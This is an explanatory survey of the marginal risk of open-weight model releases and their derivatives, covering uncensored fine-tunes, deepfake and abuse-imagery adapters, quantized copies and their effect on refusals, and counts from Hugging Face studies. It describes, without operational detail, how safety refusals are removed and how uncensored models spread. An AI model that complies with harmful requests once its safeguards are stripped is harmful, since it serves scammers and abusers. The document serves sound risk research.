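# Fine-tunes, merges, quantized copies and distilled models in the risk assessment of an open-weight release

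## What marginal risk is, and what people make from an open model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (or parameters), the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, are available for anyone to download, run and change. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: more people can access them, users can customize them more deeply, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer cannot recall copies, and the developer does not normally see how people use them.

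Customization produces derivatives. A derivative is any model that someone makes from another model's weights or outputs, and the released model it starts from is its base model.

The most familiar derivative is the fine-tune, a released model that someone has trained further on new data. A hospital group might train a general chat model on its discharge letters so that the model drafts new ones in house style. A fine-tune trained to stop refusing harmful requests is called an uncensored model. An adapter serves a similar purpose, but its maker leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small file of extra parameters that users load on top. After Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, hobbyists built large libraries of adapters for particular artistic styles. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces this growth in download records.

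Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantized copy runs on many laptops that could not hold the original. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models, usually ones with a common base. Someone with one fine-tune that is good at French and another that is good at arithmetic can average their parameters and hope to keep both skills. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). DistilBERT, a small imitation of Google's text model BERT, is an early and much-downloaded example.

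### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the risk with a release minus the risk without it. The risk without it depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and models that people would have anyway. If B stands for the baseline, S for what the release adds to it and R for the expected harm from a given threat, then

marginal risk = R(B + S) − R(B).

Almost any capable model looks dangerous if an assessment doesn't subtract the risk that already exists without the model. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same information is on the public internet.

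The assessment has six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security, and is applied to two cases, one of which is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. The first step is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case, the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures. The second step is to establish the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. The third step is to identify existing defences, such as the non-profit Stop NCII, which coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, the fifth is to judge how easily society could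 defend itself against the added risk, and the sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the other steps.

In this case, the fourth and fifth steps both depend on derivatives. Kapoor and colleagues say the added risk is that people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and that a finished fine-tune is much easier for a non-expert to use than Photoshop. Nobody can contain the base models, because many image generators run on a phone or a laptop, but they think a crackdown on distributing models tailored to this purpose is a feasible defence.

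By contrast, the researchers judged the marginal risk low in their other case, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had good tools for it, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Their judgement applied to the models of February 2024, and they expected such risks to change as capabilities grew.

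Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not show on their own that open models had raised the risk, not that the studies were wrong. They also describe the framework's limits. It covers intentional misuse but not AI takeover, it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot handle a danger that nobody has thought of.

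The assessor also chooses the baseline, which can be the world as it stands or a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. A comparison with the second baseline has to account for how well API safeguards hold, because users get around those too, and some closed developers also sell fine-tuning.

The framework's second and third steps describe a world without open models. Derivatives need no special treatment there, since a published fine-tune of Llama is an open model just as Llama is. But when a developer is deciding about one release, the baseline already includes earlier open models and their derivatives, and the developer has to decide what its own release consists of.

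### What "with the release" contains

The definition does not specify what belongs in S. On the narrowest reading, S is the model as published, with its refusals intact. This version is the easiest to test, and other people can repeat the test on the same file. But users can fine-tune away the behaviour that a developer trained in for safety, as Kapoor and colleagues observe. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) makes a related distinction between an open model and an open system. Part of a chatbot's good behaviour may come from a separate moderation filter, which a person who downloads only the weights does not get.

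A developer can instead take S to be the worst version that someone could make. The usual way to estimate this is worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model for dangerous tasks to see how capable an adversary could make it. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. The risk of the worst version is at least as high as that of the published model, since an adversary can always use the published model unchanged.

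On the broadest reading, S includes everything that people later build from the model. The resulting total is the release's risk footprint, which is all the added risk that follows from the release, including risk from derivatives. The footprint need not exceed the worst case, because the two measure different things. People may never make the worst version, or they may make thousands of mediocre derivatives, each far below the worst case, that do harm because so many people use them.

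A risk assessment also has to adjust the footprint for substitution. If Alibaba had never released Qwen, some of the people who fine-tune it would have fine-tuned Llama for the same purpose, and harm that would have happened either way is not marginal.

Whichever reading an assessor picks, a derivative can contribute to risk by three different routes.

A published derivative can raise the ceiling, which is the most dangerous thing that anyone can do with a model of that family. Training on specialized data may teach a skill that the base model lacked, while removing refusals exposes skills that it already had. The derivative may change little for a well-funded group, which could have done the training itself. Worst-case fine-tuning tests this ceiling.

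A derivative can also make an existing capability easier to reach. The image fine-tunes in Kapoor and colleagues' example do this, as does a quantized copy that lets a large model run on a home computer. The maximum capability stays the same, but more people can get close to it. A developer that tests with its own engineers and hardware will miss this effect, because those engineers already had access.

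A derivative can also be used to make other models, through further fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Any harm may then arise several steps away from the original release, in a model whose makers had no contact with the original developer. In practice, a derivative can add to risk in one of these ways without adding much in the others. For example, a quantized copy mostly widens access and is seldom used to make other models, while an obscure research fine-tune could raise the maximum capability available despite having hardly any users.

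### How many derivatives there are, and how far they descend

Most of the measurements come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models there and built family trees by linking each derivative to the parent named in its metadata. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, has 147 members across five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Across the site, fine-tunes also branch far more often than quantized copies or adapters do, and merges are rarer than the other forms.

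Most large trees are wide and shallow, with many derivatives made directly from one popular model, though a few lines of descent reach nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, and 40,922 chains from grandparent to grandchild. Each model in that count has a single parent, so about 21% of the recorded fine-tunes started from a model that was itself a fine-tune. The share that started from a third party's fine-tune is smaller, because some of those parents will be the original developer's own chat versions, which often appear on the site as fine-tunes of the raw model.

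Derivatives often have looser licences than the models they are built from. Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms. When a derivative of such a model carries a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions, even though the change may breach the original terms. An assessor who counts licence restrictions as a safeguard should therefore not expect derivatives to keep them. Derivatives are also less thoroughly documented: the original model's description is on average about twice as long.

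Most repositories attract little interest, so downloads matter as well as repository counts. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, allowing one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 in total. Of these models, 2,875 ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, and annotators determined by hand what each was derived from. Within that group, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 21% of downloads, continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general data) for 16% and quantization for 4%. The most relevant figure for a risk footprint is the 7% of downloads that go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation, which a developer would miss if it looked only at what people make directly from its own weights.

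These are averages over five years, and they hide a shift. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Longpre and colleagues also had to decide whether to credit the download of a quantized copy to the person who compressed the model or to the developer who trained it. They consider both answers valid and choose between them depending on the analysis. Assessors face the same choice when they attribute harm.

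Newer counts are larger. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, found 2,556,240 model repositories on 3 February 2026, with 741,419 recorded links from a derivative to a model it came from. By 28 February Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2,669,500. They then kept only repositories that were about six months old or more, held at least 300 mebibytes of files and had at least two likes from users. The first two conditions left 967,002 and the third cut that to 66,909. (The size condition probably excludes many adapters, whose files are small.)

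Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, and that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The second claim looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give exactly that percentage for their 2,875 models.

Counts of a base model's derivatives vary widely by source. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. That same month Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were over 300,000. For its derivative counts in *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, the newsletter Interconnects requires a model to have more than five downloads to qualify as a meaningful fine-tune.

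Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. They include automated downloads. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, have automatic tests that repeatedly download one small, old model. The counts also miss users, because a company may download a file once and serve thousands of customers with it, and copies that users share with each other aren't counted. Wang and colleagues note that downloads also don't show how people use the model.

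The family trees are also incomplete, because Laufer and colleagues could include only parents that appear in the records. Longpre and colleagues' annotators treated a model as derived only if it inherited another model's weights, so the 7% excludes student models trained from scratch on a teacher model's outputs.

None of these counts separates harmful derivatives from harmless ones. Popularity is somewhat useful for judging whether derivatives make access easier, since a tool that few people download widens access for few people. But it is a poor guide to how capable the most dangerous derivatives are. A fine-tune with a dangerous new skill could matter after a dozen downloads, and a minimum of 200 downloads or two likes would drop it from the data.

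## Fine-tunes that remove refusals or add harmful skills

A fine-tune can make a released model more dangerous in three ways. Its maker may deliberately train out the refusals, producing an uncensored model. The maker may train in a harmful skill, such as drawing a recognizable likeness of a particular woman. Or the maker may accidentally weaken the model's safety training while trying to make something harmless, such as a better coding assistant.

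### Uncensored language models

Someone who has downloaded a model can cheaply remove most of its refusals. To estimate how common such modified models are, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". As of 9 September 2025, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts matched.

Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of these models and to five unmodified ones. Sokhansanj chose the 20 to cover the main model families, favoring large, recent models that still run on high-end home hardware. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. For harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Size made no consistent difference, and a model with 14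 billion parameters ranked sixth of the 20.

The two averages aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, because most of the 20 have no unmodified counterpart among the five. One of the five, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model, complied with 39% of the requests although nobody had tried to uncensor it. Without that model, the unmodified average is about 14%.

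*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared uncensored fine-tunes with their base models on 55 harmful requests. It counted a request as answered if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. The base models answered 20.6% of the requests and the fine-tunes answered 77.6%. The study sampled only 12 fine-tunes, but the result is close to Sokhansanj's.

Both tests mainly measure willingness to comply. A phishing script counts as compliance whether or not it would fool anyone, and some of Sokhansanj's requests have little to do with danger. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, because the set covers Chinese content rules as well as European ones. Sokhansanj also argues that uncensoring a model only slightly reduces its ability. The evidence is that only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, but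 a model could produce that few and still have become worse at chemistry or programming.

The top 20 accounts host 54% of the repositories and serve 85.8% of the 43.1 million recorded downloads, and the top five alone serve 60.6%. (The paper's abstract attributes "over 60%" to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but the detailed figures show that five accounts reach that share.) Several of the largest accounts seem to specialize in converting and hosting models, including other people's, so the concentration is better evidence of where people get uncensored models than of how many people can make one. For comparison, the mainstream model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

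### Why the counts disagree

Lin and colleagues counted more uncensored models, 11,598, using data collected two months earlier. They gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face using search terms, the names of popular model families and lists of uncensored models published elsewhere. They then trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 whose developers described safety training. The classifier used each model's description and its links to other models and training datasets. The links help because an uncensored model trained further on toxic conversations is probably still uncensored, even when there is nothing about refusals in its description.

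The classifier catches models that a keyword search would miss. On models of known status, keyword matching was correct 74% of the time and the classifier 99%. The 99% may overstate the classifier's accuracy, since many of the known uncensored models came from lists and tags that already labeled them uncensored, and the classifier had access to the descriptions.

Much of the difference between the totals comes from compressed copies and differing definitions. Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 are compressed copies, nearly all of them quantized, which leaves just under 3,000 others. Lin and colleagues also count any model without effective safeguards, including models that never had any. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral published without moderation. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases by Mistral or the research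 group EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the dataset. Treating those downloads as demand for models with their refusals removed would greatly overstate that demand.

Sokhansanj's search has a different weakness. Its terms include "roleplay", which also picks up models made for ordinary fiction and games.

In May 2026, NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models uncensored by one technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Lin and colleagues had attributed only 548 models to the same technique in mid-2025, but they put compressed copies in a separate category, and NPR's figure probably includes them.

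| Source | Date of data | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including compressed copies and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Language-model repositories that match a search term |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models uncensored by one technique |

An assessor counting these fine-tunes should leave out copies when estimating the maximum harmful capability available, but include them when estimating how easily people can get these models.

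### What people use them for

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models in three places, including directories of AI applications, where they found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text generation. They identified the models behind 65 of these sites, and 52 used open models from their list. Of those 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers class both as malicious services. Sexual fiction between adults is legal in many countries, but the category also includes a site with more than 14,000 active users that reportedly hosted role-play prompts about child sexual abuse.

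They found 229 open-source programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, and judged 14 of them to be built for malicious purposes. Most of the rest were ordinary programs for running a chatbot at home. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. About 20 advertised applications, and in the others experienced users showed newcomers how to set up their own alternatives to the criminal chatbots on sale.

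So offenders do find and use these models, but the study doesn't show how much additional crime they commit as a result. About 71% of the 52 websites also offered censored or closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of their business might have survived without uncensored ones.

Other evidence of use is anecdotal. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Better data will be hard to get because people run these models on their own computers. The models also have legitimate users, including security researchers and police who simulate possible attacks.

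### Fine-tunes that teach a harmful skill

The evidence that public fine-tunes add harmful skills to language models is thin. Lin and colleagues found 413 models whose descriptions or tags mention offensive cybersecurity, some of them from companies that sell hacking assistants. But the models' makers wrote those labels, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether the training had made any model better at hacking than its base model.

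The evidence on image models is much stronger. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion can draw a convincing woman, but it can't draw a convincing likeness of a particular student, because its training data had no pictures of her. Fine-tuning the model on pictures of her adds that ability.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 public models made to depict identifiable people. Nearly all were on Civitai, and together the models had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers examined 2,000 of the models more closely and found that 96% depicted women. They saw no sign that any of the subjects had consented. Most of the models are adapters,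 which people can make on a home computer.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Many descriptions signal sexual use, although Civitai bans sexual images of real people. The count may overstate the harm, because some models will have been used for parody or fan art and others may not work well. It may also understate the harm, because it leaves out models shared privately and one download can produce any number of images.

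The researchers also found that people made these models at a faster rate after Black Forest Labs released a new image generator, Flux, in August 2024. People could already make the same kind of fine-tune from Stable Diffusion, so this is some evidence that Flux added to the total rather than just replacing Stable Diffusion. The evidence is weak because numbers were already rising.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, covers the most serious version of the problem in *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on one dark web forum in December 2025, some of which produce likenesses of identified victims of abuse. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They also recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.

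The Internet Watch Foundation attributes much of this to cheap fine-tuning, and says production has moved "from technical specialists to ordinary users". That is plausible, but its figures don't show what share of the material came from fine-tunes. The foundation also says in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that the video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Open video models also became much more widely available in 2025, so part of the increase could come from better base models.

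The number of derivatives is a better indicator of harm for image generators than for language models. A developer can establish with one test that people can fine-tune its image generator to depict a real person, but the harm depends on how many people do so, since each new fine-tune can harm a new victim. Once an uncensored version of a chatbot is available, further uncensored versions do little that the first one doesn't.

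Lawmakers have begun to target the fine-tunes themselves. When the Internet Watch Foundation published its report, the UK Parliament was close to passing a bill that would criminalize making, possessing or supplying a model designed to generate child abuse images. Kapoor and colleagues thought this sort of crackdown was feasible. It should work better on public sites than on dark web forums, because people can share adapters privately and run them offline.

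### Safety lost by accident

Laboratory studies have found that training a model on harmless data can make it comply with more harmful requests. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, checked whether this happens in published fine-tunes. They started with a census of about 2,700 derivatives of four small language models on Hugging Face, filtered it by keyword and quality of documentation, and picked a varied group by hand. Their main results compare eight Llama and four Qwen derivatives with the chat versions released by Meta and Alibaba. Their safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model doesn't comply with, averaged over five sets of tests.

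On average, the Llama models scored 4.9 points lower than the official chat version, and the Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher, but individual results varied widely. One of the eight Llama models is Meta's raw model from before any chat training, so it isn't a fine-tune of the chat version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, mostly because of one model that lost 14.2. Among the Qwen models, a coding assistant lost 13.5 points, while a model trained to call software functions gained 18.5. The function-calling model had also become far more likely to refuse harmless requests, so its gain is not good evidence of better judgement.

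The sample also includes models meant to be unsafe. One of them, a Llama model with its refusals removed, lost only 1.9 points. Either the removal barely worked, or these tests don't measure its effect well in such a small model. The study shows that an ordinary fine-tune can lose a lot of safety, but 12 hand-picked models can't show how often that happens. DeepSeek's Qwen derivative, which had 39% compliance in Sokhansanj's test, may be another example of this loss.

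Accidental loss of refusals probably adds little to deliberate misuse. An attacker can download a deliberately uncensored model, and the models in Han and Takahashi's sample also scored about nine points lower on general knowledge and reasoning. The people at risk are ordinary users, such as the customers of a company that runs its help desk on a public fine-tune without retesting it. The six-step framework for marginal risk covers only intentional misuse, so an assessor following it has to consider these users separately.

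### What a public uncensored copy adds to the risk

A developer's worst-case fine-tuning already tests the ceiling, and a skilled attacker could make an uncensored version on the day of release. When a stranger publishes one a week later, the main effect is to spare unskilled users the work. (Fine-tunes that add a skill are different. The developer's test covers them only if the developer trained for the same skill, with data at least as good.)

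How much a fine-tune adds to the risk depends on what else the crime requires. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should write down which attacker they have in mind before they test a model. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing that attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the relevant field (such as biology), organization, infrastructure, money and time.

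Suppose 1,000 people want to send scam messages, and 50 of them could uncensor a model themselves. If the scam requires nothing else, a public uncensored copy raises the number of equipped scammers from 50 to 1,000. Now suppose 1,000 people want to make a dangerous pathogen, but only two have the necessary laboratory skills. A public uncensored copy equips at most two more people who could make the pathogen, and none if those two could already have uncensored a model.

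The pathogen case still matters, because one success could do more harm than all the scams together. How much a public uncensored copy adds to that risk depends on whether capable biologists could usually uncensor a model themselves, or have a colleague who could. If many of them couldn't, the copy removes a real obstacle. An assessment that describes the attacker only as "low-skilled" or "expert" leaves out the person who gains most from a ready-made copy, who is an expert in biology but a novice with computers.

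A public copy also saves its users less work than it used to. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensoring a model used to be a job for a senior data scientist, and that anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. Easier tools probably explain much of the rise from 600 to over 6,000 models, so the number of copies can grow while each one makes less difference. The underlying risk hasn't fallen, because people who once had to wait for a public copy can now make their own. For a new release, it is safer to assume that anyone who can run the model can run it without refusals, whether or not someone has published an uncensored copy.

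Published copies will still have some advantages, because uncensoring doesn't always work well. In Sokhansanj's test, compliance varied a good deal among the 20 modified models. Users who download from a popular account with a good reputation avoid trial and error, which may be one reason downloads are so concentrated.

Even a convenient copy adds little if people already have an uncensored model that does the job just as well. For some purposes, old models seem to be good enough. The most common model on the 52 websites in Lin and colleagues' study was a derivative of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Eighteen of the sites still used it. Sellers on underground forums claimed that their chatbots ran on GPT-J, which dates from 2021. A new open model with better reasoning probably won't help much if someone wants erotic role-play or a crude scam message.

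For hacking, a model's ability matters more. A model that can find and exploit software flaws that earlier open models miss would give unskilled users something new, and its uncensored copies would matter even if thousands of weaker ones were already online. Assessors have to compare models task by task, on hardware that the users in question own. Zhang describes an example from OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss. Other open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss on questions about practical biology lab work. An uncensored gpt-oss would have added little for that task if people could already get uncensored versions of those models. But the result doesn't show whether it would have added little for hacking, or for users whose computers can run gpt-oss but not the much larger Kimi K2.

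## Quantized copies, mirrors and the applications built on them

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mostly on memory, because the computer has to hold all of the model's parameters while it works. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes (GB). Quantizing it to 4 bits per parameter cuts that to 13.5 GB.

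Quantizing a model from 16 bits to four is a kind of rounding, because four bits can encode only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. In one common method, a program splits the parameters into groups of 64. If the values in one group run from −0.12 to 0.18, the program spreads 16 levels evenly across that range, 0.02 apart. It numbers the levels from 0 to 15 and stores only the number of the level nearest to each parameter. A parameter of 0.0734 becomes level 10, which the computer reads back as 0.08. The file must also record where each group's levels start and how far apart they are. If each of those two numbers takes 16 bits, the file uses an average of 4.5 bits per parameter, and the 27-billion-parameter model comes to about 15.2 GB.

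Actual file sizes vary. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) gives 14.1 GB for the 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 8B takes about 6 GB in the 4-bit format tested in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026), probably because that format leaves the model's large vocabulary tables at 16 bits.

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Fits on | Size at 4 bits | Fits on |
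|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB | 4 GB | A laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | A data-centre card with 80 GB | 13.5 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | Several servers | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB cards |

These sizes leave out working memory, which holds the conversation so far and grows with its length. The University of Virginia's *GPU Memory Requirements* estimates that Gemma 3 27B at 4 bits needs 17.6 GB in total for a conversation of 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), 27.4 GB for 32,000 tokens and 61 GB for 128,000. Someone with a 24 GB card can chat with the model but will struggle to use it to search a large program for security flaws.

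Quantization also changes which model is best for a given computer. A computer with 16 GB of memory available for parameters can hold 8 billion of them at 16 bits each or 32 billion at 4 bits. In the tests reported in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), 4-bit models were the most accurate for a fixed amount of memory. Below 4 bits, rounding reduced accuracy more than the additional parameters improved it.

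### What compression does to ability and refusals

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how much of its above-chance score a model keeps after quantization, across 76 combinations of model, method and number of bits. Size made a large difference among the Qwen3 models. At 4 bits, the model with 0.6 billion parameters kept 70.8% of its score, the 8-billion model kept 95.9% and the 14-billion model kept 98.1%. At 3 bits, the 14-billion model kept 87.9%, and at 2 bits all five sizes kept less than a tenth. Scores for knowledge and reasoning fell more than those for common sense.

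Results on specialist tests are less reassuring. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell by between 0% and 19.7% at 4 bits, and that performance on a test of medical safety fell by up to 28.3%. The largest multiple-choice loss was in a model that its makers had fine-tuned for medicine, and a model's size did not predict its loss. A 4-bit copy could therefore be noticeably worse than its original at, say, virology, even if its general scores barely change.

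An assessor shouldn't rely on that loss, though. Several people usually compress the same popular model by different methods, and a malicious user can pick the copy that works best. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found large drops on most tasks with five 4-bit methods, while a sixth method often stayed within 2.5% or 5% of the original. Developers can reduce the loss further by simulating the rounding during a short period of extra training. Yvinec and Culliton report that this roughly halved the drop in Gemma 3's ability to predict text.

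The evidence on refusals is more confusing. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in several formats. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular with home users. Of the 11 copies made with two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, 7 refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often, although the quality of their ordinary answers held steady or improved.

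In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their quantized copies. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of requests designed to get around refusals, against 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was more likely than the original to produce harmful text in a test that made refusing harder. The third model showed no significant change. The Q4_K_M format had no significant effect on the two models Kaya tried it on, and no 8-bit copy differed significantly from its original after correction for the number of tests.

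To find out why the results differ, Kaya made further copies with random errors as large as the real rounding errors. On average, these errors barely changed the models' behaviour. Reversing the real errors tended to push behaviour the other way, so the effect seems to depend on the pattern of rounding in each copy. That would help explain why the two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B compressed with GPTQ. Kadadekar's copy refused about 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied about 5 points less often. The studies also used different requests. Both have a single author and rely mainly on language models to judge the answers, and neither includes models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

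These shifts, like the refusals that some fine-tunes lose by accident, matter less for deliberate misuse than for a company that puts a 4-bit copy in its app and relies on the developer's tests of the 16-bit original. Kaya advises testing each copy against its original.

### Who makes the copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces uncensored models from the people who make them to the programs that use them. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 English, Chinese and Japanese terms and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of these as false matches and sorted the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

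That is about 2.4 compressed copies per original, but they are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 of them, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Lin and colleagues' count from July 2025 had a similar balance.

Making uncensored models and compressing them are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models, but 61% of them published just one, and only 24% also published compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest alone made 36%, using a partly automated process and a public page where people request conversions. The third-largest doesn't specialize in uncensored models, which make up 6% of the more than 26,000 models it has converted. Uncensored models therefore reach home computers largely through services that compress almost anything people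 ask for.

Production sped up after an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounts for 54% of the originals from early 2026. If that share applies to the whole later period, other methods produced about 155 a month, more than the earlier total, so the tool probably doesn't explain the entire rise. But 21% of originals have no label for the method used, and some of those may also have come from the tool.

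All these counts depend on a single pass by one classifier. No person checked a sample of its decisions, so nobody knows how many models it mislabelled or missed. The study also counts repositories, which can contain duplicate weights. It covers only Hugging Face and leaves out copies on the Chinese site ModelScope, in other model libraries and on private servers, so the true number of copies per original could well be higher than 2.4.

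### Applications follow ease of installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. GPT-5 classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues had judged only about 6% of such programs to be malicious. Much of the gap may come from different definitions of "malicious". 10a Labs' category includes hacking, fraud and malware, but also programs for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The dataset has 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 dedicated malware generators, so even if all of these were classed as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious programs must be something else. Most of the applications also seem obscure. Together they have about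 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or roughly seven each.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the automated tool led to a surge in new models. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications tracks how easy models are to install more closely than how many are uploaded. The strongest evidence is that 43% of the applications mention in their instructions one library of ready-compressed models that users can install with a single command, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models available in that library powers 30% of the applications.

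The timing is weaker evidence. Coding assistants also improved a lot in 2025, which made it easier to write applications of every kind, and 10a Labs didn't compare the growth with growth across GitHub. Its data end about four months after the production surge began, which may be too early to see applications based on the new models. Still, the figures are a good reason not to measure access by the number of uncensored models, because a thousand new uploads may add fewer users than one compressed copy in a widely used library.

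Repositories also show little about what people run. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes an internet scan by two security groups that found 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running a popular program for local models. Nearly half had settings that let the model use other software, for instance to execute code. According to The Hacker News (2026), 201 of the computers (about 0.1%) used instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. That count doesn't include uncensored models running with ordinary instructions. The scan also can't detect the many home computers that don't accept connections from the internet.

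### Removing an original leaves its copies

A compressed copy of a model works without the original's file. If Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, every copy in another account stays online until someone deletes that too, and Hugging Face can't delete copies on people's own disks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw after discovering a hazard.

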